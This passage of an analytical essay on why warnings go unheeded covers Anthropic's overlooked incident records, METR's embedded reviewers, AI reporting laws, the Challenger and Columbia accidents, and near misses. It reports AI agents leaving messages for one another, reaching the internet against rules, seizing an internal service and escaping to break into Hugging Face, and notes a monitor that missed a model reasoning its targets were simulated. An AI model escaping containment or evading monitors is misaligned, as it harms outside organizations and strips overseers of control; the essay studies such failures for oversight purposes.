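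The earliest of the three dated from April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that had built the tests left the test environments open to the internet without either of them knowing. Two of the affected organizations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and no one had concealed it. The speed of the search suggests that it was missed mainly because nobody had looked. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly and that live monitoring would have helped.

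The July search also missed a set of records, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The records contained evidence of a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unread for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

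Finding all four known incidents again is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that the search would catch nearly everything. A search that catches 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also reports that one type of monitor would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. If AI systems read the records of other AI systems, they add another level at which a warning can be weakened.

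Anthropic also softened its first account of these incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making the models behave as intended). It withdrew that reading in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

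Congress also received the milder version. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the company sent a letter saying the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that explanation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that it could have handled the letter better. Anthropic published the correction itself, and had said in July that its account might change. Still, for about six weeks outsiders had only the company's first, more comfortable interpretation.

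Besides the unread test runs, Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The company disclosed the gap in its risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Anthropic searched its records and published the results. Developers that have never searched may have similar incidents in their files, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't.

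### What outside reviewers can pass on

Outsiders with access to a company could catch evidence that the company overlooks or softens. METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 is a useful test of this because the terms of access changed within a few weeks.

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have known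 it.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw only that internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. By then the company had announced a stronger arrangement, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that gives a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff began working inside Anthropic with company equipment. Anthropic can't block their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions.

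METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so its readers at least know that something is missing, which readers of an ordinary company report may not know.

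The evidence remained ambiguous even with more access. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who want to judge that for themselves can't see everything METR saw.

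SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the arrangement does not make METR a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that those supervisors have legal authority.

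Gyges is right about authority, but the banking comparison also shows that legal powers don't prevent softening. Before 2008, regulators had supervisors with legal powers inside the largest American banks, and they did not stop the crisis. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff hesitated to disagree with their superiors. METR has already been useful as a source of information, since the public would not otherwise have learned that the monitoring looked weaker from inside.

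Outside reviewers can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot review of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewers who learn of an incident at one company could search for similar ones at the others without waiting for a public disclosure. But even a perfect review of all four would miss passive loss of control that happened outside those companies.

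### A change spread across many public bodies

The evidence about institutions that use AI belongs to bodies with little reason to talk to one another. Imagine that each of these notices something in the same year:

| Body | What it notices | Why the others may not hear |
|---|---|---|
| Labor ministry | Hardly anyone is training as a caseworker | It publishes the figure among hundreds of others, as news about jobs |
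| Financial regulator | Most lenders rely on the same two AI models | The law protects what banks tell it in confidence |
| Courts | Judges rely on AI summaries of long case files | Each court runs its own affairs and nobody collects the practice |
| Defense ministry | Officers have seconds to approve what software proposes | The information is classified |

Each observation has an innocent explanation, and each body would be right to accept it on its own evidence. If the observations were as informative as the five independent signals in the earlier calculation, a body with one of them would put the probability of danger at about 3%, while someone with five of them would put it at 71%. If each body reports only dangers that it considers more than 10% likely, none will send a report, and the prime minister's office may take their silence as a sign that all is well.

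Greater openness would solve only part of this. The labor ministry's figure is already public, and the courts aren't hiding anything. A ministry that read all four reports might still treat jobs, banking, justice and defense as separate subjects, as the Federal Reserve's committee did with housing and finance. Someone needs to be assigned to ask whether the reports describe parts of the same change.

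### What reporting laws require

A law can oblige a company to tell the authorities about an incident that it would prefer to keep quiet. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, found that governments and companies had no shared framework for recognizing loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They urged governments to consider mandatory reporting. The European Union and California now both require it of the developers of the most advanced models. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act:

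| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days for a first report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
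| Start | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and the developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of "loss of human control", according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that in November the AI Office gave an advisory body an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. These steps begin to combine evidence, but they still focus mostly on the models and their developers.

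Neither law would have done much about the incidents in Anthropic's files. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for incidents in records that nobody reads. Even after discovery, the three incidents that the company announced in July probably fell outside California's definition, because no one reported deaths or injuries and the models were not deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls. It is less clear whether they would have met the European definition, which is broader.

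Victims can't be relied on to supply the missing information, since the organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, asks who else the summer's incidents affected. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute gave very different amounts of detail about them, and asks what a standard disclosure form should contain. A standard form would at least let people compare incidents.

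The larger difficulty for noticing a gradual loss of control is that these laws depend on incidents. The imaginary benefits agency might go ten years without one while its officials stopped reading files. Europe's rules for high-risk systems come closer to addressing this, because they cover software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and they require human oversight. But lawmakers have postponed them. Xinhua reports that they will apply from December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline has the law taking full effect in 2028. Until the rules apply, an agency could keep delegating decisions to software without them requiring anyone to check.

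California's law could also lose some of its force. Mowshowitz describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. A single national reporting channel might suit a danger that crosses state lines, provided the federal rules require at least as much as the state rules they replace.

### Protecting staff who speak out

Legal protection mainly helps when people soften their warnings out of fear. IMF economists who worried about offending powerful governments might have written more bluntly if they had felt safe. Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees of AI developers to disclose risks. If an employee who assesses or manages serious safety risks reports a catastrophic danger, SB 53 bars the developer from punishing them. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.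 The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

These protections would not have helped with the leads of 2001. Williams sent his memo through the proper channel, and the Minneapolis agents argued with headquarters for weeks, but nobody who heard them had the job of putting their evidence together. The laws are also written for someone who knows of a particular danger or violation. A caseworker who notices that colleagues have stopped reading files works for an agency instead of an AI developer, has no violation to report, and may not even think of the change as a warning.

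### A central warning office

When no one has a duty to warn, an organization can create an office with that job. Ikani notes that from 1978 to 2011 the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who was responsible for explicit warning about developments of major concern. The officer worked across all the intelligence agencies and could issue a warning even when regional specialists disagreed.

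The office's best-known success came in 1990. On 25 July Charles Allen, who then held the office, put the chance that Iraq would attack Kuwait at 60%, while many officials thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing. On 1 August he warned that an attack was about to happen, but the government did little with the warning, and Iraq invaded the next day. The office still existed in the summer of 2001, but nobody there or anywhere else connected the Phoenix memo with the Moussaoui case. The office could combine only the information it received, and even the heads of the FBI's own units had not seen the memo.

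After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center to pool what the agencies knew. On 25 December 2009, a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit. His father had told the US embassy in Nigeria the month before that he was worried about his son, and other agencies held more relevant information. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2010 that the center was not organized to do its job properly, and that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. Access to information had improved a great deal since 2001, but it was still unclear who was responsible for combining it.

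The US government abolished the warning officer's post in 2011 and left warning to the other intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or subject. A sensible argument for this is that specialists know their subjects best and may leave warning to a separate office if one exists. The argument is weaker for a development that belongs to no single region or subject. Specialists in labor, finance, courts and defense could each do excellent work and still conclude that the question spanning their fields was someone else's responsibility.

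The record of one office in one country can't show whether such offices work, especially since its successes may be secret. But it suggests that such an office needs the power to demand information and a named person whose job is to combine that information. After the financial crisis, Congress told a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system, and gave it a research office that could require data from financial firms. A similar office for AI could ask all ministries, courts and regulators how long they could keep working without their AI systems and whom they would call in to help. It would be the first to notice if forty agencies had all named the same few retired caseworkers.

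## How repeated small failures come to seem normal

A warning sign can reach the right people and fail to alarm them because they have seen it before and nothing bad happened. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a seal in one of its rocket boosters had failed. The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had been finding damaged seals since 1981, and each time the shuttle had returned safely.

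The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People notice a departure from a safety standard, study it and decide it is acceptable. When no disaster follows, they judge the next departure against the one they accepted instead of the original standard. In *System Effects*, a later comparison of NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan argues that concealment can't explain them because everyone at the agency knew about the problems. That claim is too strong for Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quoted NASA's chief astronaut, who called the seal that failed "the secret seal", so the filtering of information played a part too. But the people who knew most about the seals also kept approving flights.

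### The seals before Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each "field joint" between segments, with the second ring as a backup. A similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no damage.

Doubts about the design came before the first flight. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but NASA kept the basic design. By the end of 1982, its managers had accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived that requirement in March 1983, about a week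 before the next launch.

The Presidential Commission traced how NASA and Thiokol then dealt with the damage. These four flights mattered most:

| Flight | Damage | Explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Holes in the protective putty let a jet of gas through | Nobody raised it at the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Holes in the putty again | Acceptable, because erosion could not exceed a calculated 0.090 inches |
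| January 1985 | Soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Exceptionally cold weather before launch | "Accept risk" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 inches | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal | Keep flying, with a stronger leak test and a review before each launch |

The decisive change came in 1984, when ring erosion below a calculated limit began to count as expected behavior instead of a violation of the design. Thiokol had shown in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away could still hold pressure, and it calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, which left a safety margin of about 5%. When inspectors found almost twice the supposed maximum in June 1985, managers blamed the leak test on that joint and went on trusting the calculation for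 the others. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later pointed out to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, that if the analysis was wrong about one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other kind too.

The leak test was causing damage. Crews blew air between the rings to check them, and NASA raised the pressure to make the test more reliable, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings in flight. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, but after the change more than half did. Eight of the nine flights from April 1985 to mid-January 1986 came back with signs of heat or gas at the seals somewhere in the boosters.

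In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, requiring the problem to be resolved or explained before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. He later agreed with a commissioner that the criteria for flight had risen as the experience of erosion rose. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why he had recommended closing it, the engineer Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

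The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged field joints, saw that their temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and found no pattern. Among all the earlier flights, all four at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever compared the temperatures of the damaged and undamaged flights.

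### Not rule-breaking, and not quite gambling

Most of these decisions followed the rules, although the word "deviance" suggests misconduct. Engineers reported and analyzed the damage, presented it at formal reviews and collected signatures. Even the waivers were an official procedure. NASA kept changing the limit on acceptable damage through these procedures, so engineers could accept the damage without knowingly breaking a rule. Vaughan argues that completing every required step reassured them that they had done everything possible for safety.

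The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on NASA's second shuttle accident, rejects the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's managers thought each flight was safe. This matters for prevention because penalties can deter people who knowingly take risks but do little to deter people who sincerely see no danger.

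Vaughan identifies three patterns that made the danger hard to see. Signals were mixed when clean flights followed a damaged one, and weak when the cause looked like a freak event, such as record cold. They became routine when damage happened so often that it seemed to confirm how the machine worked. In those cases, NASA treated another damaged ring as further evidence that the design could tolerate damage, when it should have been treated as further evidence that the design was faulty.

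Some engineers never accepted the seal problems as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that a failed field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". His colleague Robert Ebeling began an October memo with "HELP!" and later told other engineers that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. Normalization describes the view that prevailed at NASA, which these men lacked the authority to change.

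### Why the drift goes one way

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described a similar build-up in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), based on official inquiries. He called it an incubation period, during which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate for years, but nobody notices or understands them. In 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Waste heaps in the area had slipped before, and local officials had written to the coal authority about the danger to the school. Turner's idea is broader than Vaughan's because it also includes warning signs that nobody saw, while normalization requires people to have seen a problem and accepted it.

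Neither idea fully explains why standards usually slip toward danger. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a reason in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organization has to stay within limits on cost, workload and safety. Managers try to cut costs and employees try to reduce their workload, and both tend to move work closer to the safety limit. People feel the cost and workload limits constantly, through monthly budgets and daily tiredness, but may not discover the safety limit until they cross it.

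Extra layers of protection can hide the movement toward failure. If one layer weakens but another still works, nothing visibly goes wrong, so nobody sees a reason to restore the first. In April 1985, the shuttle's primary O-ring failed, but the backup held and the shuttle landed safely. At the imaginary benefits agency, officials could check files less and less carefully while an appeals tribunal corrected the worst mistakes. The savings would appear in every budget, and the agency's leaders might take the tribunal's corrections as proof that the system was sound.

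Rasmussen's model is useful because it shows that drift can happen without anyone choosing it, though it gives no way to calculate how near an organization is to an accident. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, in which each institution responds sensibly to cost and competition.

### Columbia as a second test

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the joint before it flew another shuttle. It also reorganized its management and created a new safety office. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing 82 seconds after launch.

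Foam strikes violated the shuttle's specifications, just as seal damage had, but foam had been hitting shuttles for years. Engineers treated the damage as a maintenance problem because crews already expected to replace heat-resistant tiles after each flight. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower status in the tracking system than similar earlier strikes. They set the deadline for a solution after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's record of past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

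After Challenger, NASA began to label problems "in-family" if they fell within past experience, so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. This reform itself helped make repeated failures seem normal, because a violation got less attention once it had recurred.

The board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organizational causes of the first accident. This is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, notes. But the lowered status and the postponed deadlines are matters of record. Thiokol's engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the seals, while the board found no similar series of memos about foam, which suggests that people had accepted the foam even more completely.

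NASA successfully redesigned the joint that had failed on Challenger, so the loss of Columbia doesn't prove that organizations can't learn. But NASA left most of the pressures on its managers in place. It never fully carried out the main safety reform the Challenger commission had asked for, an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, each space center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. The shuttle program also lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade while it kept up its launch schedule.

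### When relaxing is reasonable

A good objection to this argument is that repeated success is evidence of safety. Someone who has crossed a bridge a thousand times has reason to trust it, and an organization that never relaxed after success would waste money on dangers it had good reason to dismiss. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and most of the ones NASA accepted never hurt anyone. Investigators who start from two disasters will always find the fatal anomaly among the accepted ones, just as historians find neglected warnings before every surprise attack.

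How far NASA should have relaxed is partly a question of arithmetic. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight has the same independent probability *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.12

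A shuttle that destroyed itself on almost one flight in eight would still have had about a one in twenty chance of completing 24 safe flights, as NASA's had. The record did make a loss rate of one in two or one in four very hard to believe, so NASA had learned something from it. But it did little to settle the important disagreement within NASA. Feynman found that estimates of the loss rate ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' rate and was almost certain at the managers' rate. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely at the start should therefore still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% chance after all 24 flights.

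Each additional safe flight adds only a little evidence that the shuttle is reliable. After Challenger, the shuttle flew safely 87 times in a row, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.4%, or about one flight in thirty. In September 2001, a NASA official testified that improvements had cut the shuttle's risk more than fivefold. He may have had engineering reasons for this claim, but there were too few flights to confirm it from the flight record alone.

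The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Safe launches in mild weather revealed little about how a joint would behave at 31°F. In NASA's own record, the damage was getting worse, and the leak test was making it more frequent. Relaxing is fairly safe when the record is long, conditions are steady and people would notice if things began to go wrong, but none of these was true of the seals.

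### How people react to near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It shows both that something went wrong and that the result was fine, but experiments suggest that people give too much weight to the good result. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students and people who worked in the space industry to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, but in one the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third luck saved the spacecraft from a serious problem. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

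In a second exercise, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm threatened. Those who knew of earlier near misses took the risk more often. The same probability of a storm felt less dangerous to them, although they did not think a storm was less likely.

Later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people tended to relax when a near miss was described as a disaster that did not occur, and became more careful when it was described as one that almost occurred. These studies are short exercises with hypothetical stakes, and they can't show how a team of engineers will think after several years. But they show that people can draw false comfort from luck without years of habit or a launch schedule, so the problem is less likely to have been peculiar to NASA.

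Whole populations also adjust to unusual conditions. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (Frances Moore and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016. Unusual temperatures made people post more about the weather, but the effect was weaker where similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. People seemed to judge what weather was normal by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

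The researchers also measured the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made it worse, even where people had stopped remarking on them. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence that a problem has gone away. Twitter users are not a random sample, and nobody has shown that attitudes to AI change at the same speed. If they did, an arrangement that would once have shocked people could seem ordinary within a decade, about as long as the benefits agency took to stop reading its files.

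### AI agents and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by running programs or sending messages. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, and developers have no complete defense against this. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's observation that companies let agents take consequential actions anyway, and that they drop human checks because nothing went wrong last time. In Rehberger's view, these companies wrongly conclude that their security is strong because no attack has succeeded yet.

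This is the same reasoning error NASA made, but conditions change faster with AI because attackers adapt and companies keep replacing their models. There is also less to inspect after a near miss. NASA could recover its boosters from the sea and examine the O-rings, while an agent that narrowly avoids causing harm leaves only a log that someone has to read. The essay offers no measurements, however, so it doesn't establish how many companies behave this way. Some may have openly decided that an agent is worth the risk, which is ordinary risk-taking rather than this error.

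The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gives a more detailed case. OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out how its staff responded to a series of signs in 2026:

| Date | What AI agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a test | Responders traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
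| 4–6 July | Made an internal service crash after taking control of it | Investigators shut the service down and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Escaped by another route and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI has since accepted that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

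Earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same weakness and given up, as IST notes from the company's first disclosure. A weakness that models encounter but fail to exploit can look like a working barrier. It may not stop a more capable or more persistent model, just as a joint that sealed in mild weather did not seal in the cold. Public accounts don't show whether anyone at OpenAI knew of those earlier attempts at the time or was reassured by them.

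The comparison with Challenger has limits, because the signs came over about ten weeks instead of several years, and there is no record of managers formally raising the amount of escape they would tolerate. Filtering also explains part of the failure, since the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating. The case most resembles Challenger in the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. After agents had done something that the test environment was supposed to make impossible, staff first let the test continue, then fixed the faults they had found and started again.

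### When nobody wrote the standard down

Normalization of deviance requires a standard to deviate from. The standard for the seals was no contact with hot gas, and the standard for OpenAI's tests was no unauthorized access to the internet. Anyone can check whether those standards were met. But no specification sets how much of a judge's reasoning should be the judge's own, or how many people in a country should know how to run its benefits system without software.

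The nearest thing to a fixed standard may be the law that makes officials at the benefits agency sign each decision, but they can obey it without reading the files. Otherwise, people judge the practice by what is usual, and that changes as the practice does. Suppose officials spend 20 minutes on each file in the first year, and the agency cuts that time by a fifth every year because no scandal has followed. Each cut looks modest compared with the year before. After ten years, officials spend about two minutes on a file, and recent hires have never seen it done differently.

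The Aberfan disaster shows that the lack of a standard can be the fault. The inquiry found that the coal authority had no policy on the safety of its waste heaps, so no one could say that a particular heap violated policy.

The promises people made when they introduced a system can serve as standards for it. The agency presumably told the legislature that software would only advise, that officials would read each file and that staff could return to manual work if necessary. If these assurances were written down with numbers, they would serve as a design specification and give later measurements a fixed baseline. They are easiest to write at the start, before anyone has a reason to defend a lower figure.

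Some changes in practice are improvements, however, and the first year's 20 minutes may have been more than many files needed. A written standard should allow changes, but require people to make them openly and to give a better reason than that no disaster has happened.

### Protecting standards and counting near misses

A written standard is not enough, because officials can waive it, as they did with NASA's rule requiring a backup. Mulloy, who was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, could both impose a launch constraint and waive it. The natural remedy is to give the power to change standards to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule or the budget. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding and control over all technical requirements and waivers.

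There is little evidence that this works. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011 and lost no more crews, but by the earlier calculation that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%, and other things had changed as well. Independence can also leave a safety body uninformed. Vaughan writes that NASA's outside safety panel visited only occasionally and rarely heard about problems that engineers did not already consider serious. An independent body therefore needs its own access to the raw records and the ability to run its own tests.

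The same reasoning counts against leaving safety rules entirely to the AI companies that have to meet them. It also applies to the benefits agency, whose managers would gain from every cut in reading time. They could propose a cut, and an outside auditor could approve it if officials still caught most of the errors planted in their files. This audit would cost money and sometimes delay a harmless change, but it seems worthwhile when the change would be hard to undo because experienced caseworkers would have left.

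The other remedy is to treat near misses as failures. NASA did so in 2005, when a large piece of foam broke off during the first shuttle launch after the Columbia disaster but did no serious harm. According to BTW Media, NASA paused flights again and redesigned part of the tank before the next launch. Two years earlier, it might have recorded the same event as another in-family problem.

An organization can't stop for every anomaly, though, and if it tried, its staff would soon avoid reporting them. Ride's question to Mulloy suggests a narrower rule. When something happens that the safety analysis had ruled out, the analysis has failed, even if no one was hurt, and work that depends on it should stop until someone has explained why. The 0.171 inches of erosion would have met this test in June 1985, and so would the agents' access to the internet in May 2026. Routine damage within the predicted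 range would not, so the rule works only if predictions are narrow enough for events to contradict them.

Near misses still occur when control slips away gradually, but they are harder to recognize. Suppose the benefits agency's software stops working one morning and the supplier restores it by the evening. Payments go out a day late, and the agency praises the quick recovery in its report. If the agency treated the day as a failure, it would have to find out how many cases its staff decided by hand during the outage, and what would have happened to claimants if the outage had lasted a month.

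## Warnings that are heard but not acted on

By 1986, NASA's managers had largely stopped seeing damaged seals as a warning, but leaders can also understand a warning and still do too little or act too late. For months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Joseph Stalin received reports of a coming attack, some of which named a date. He suspected Britain wanted to drag him into the war, and he feared mobilizing would provoke Hitler. The order putting border troops on alert went out only hours before the invasion and reached many units too late.

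### Why surprise succeeds despite warning

In a 1980 article, *Surprise Despite Warning*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the victims of most sudden attacks had some warning, and were surprised mainly because their leaders would not believe it or did not respond quickly enough. Leaders wait for clearer evidence, give diplomacy another week, or hold off for fear that preparing for war will start one. Each delay may be sensible, but together they can use up all the time the warning gave.

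Betts (1978) also argues, in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that no reform can end intelligence failures. He describes many sources of error as dilemmas, in which correcting one mistake makes another more likely. A Senate committee found that during the Cyprus crisis of 1974, US officials had relied too much on the newest raw reports and neglected analysts' considered judgments. Before the October 1973 war, officials had made the opposite mistake, disregarding worrying reports because they contradicted analysts' judgments. An instruction to trust the analysts would have helped during the Cyprus crisis but done harm before the 1973 war.

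Reorganization has a similar record. After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel proposed an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central office to evaluate reports. Betts notes that each proposal had an American counterpart, yet American intelligence also failed to foresee the war. He also doubts that having more advisers argue in front of a leader helps much, because it strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones, and a non-expert leader struggles to choose between experts who disagree.

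Some failures will always happen, but any particular one might have been avoided, and it may be possible to make them rarer. The claim that failures are inevitable is also hard to refute, since every failure after a reform seems to confirm it. The claim is useful in practice because it draws attention to the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. An organization that can't eliminate both can at least work out which does more harm.

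### What foiled attacks have in common

Betts drew mainly on attacks that succeeded, while Erik Dahl also studied foiled ones. Dahl found that broad strategic warnings were common before the successful attacks but seldom led to action. In the foiled cases, prevention required both precise intelligence and leaders willing to act on it, a point that also arises in the debate over Pearl Harbor.

Two cases show the difference between a specific warning and a general one. In June 1993 the FBI arrested men who were mixing explosives in a garage in Queens, New York, to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two tunnels and a federal building. An informant, Emad Salem, had been recording them for weeks. In August 1998 al-Qaida bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The ambassador in Nairobi had repeatedly told Washington that her building was vulnerable, and officials knew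 that al-Qaida had people in the city, but no one had told them when or how an attack would come.

Leaders willing to act on warnings had often suffered a recent failure. The FBI stopped working with its informant Emad Salem in 1992 and took him back only after a bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people in February 1993. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy trusted its codebreakers before the Battle of Midway.

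Dahl's method probably undervalues broad warnings. If a general warning leads an embassy to move back from the street, and the attackers give up, nobody records a foiled plot. A safer building in Nairobi would also have saved lives, even if nobody had known the date of the attack. Specific warnings don't always work, as Stalin showed. Still, Dahl is right that leaders may ignore a warning because it gives them nothing in particular to do, which Betts's emphasis on disbelief can obscure.

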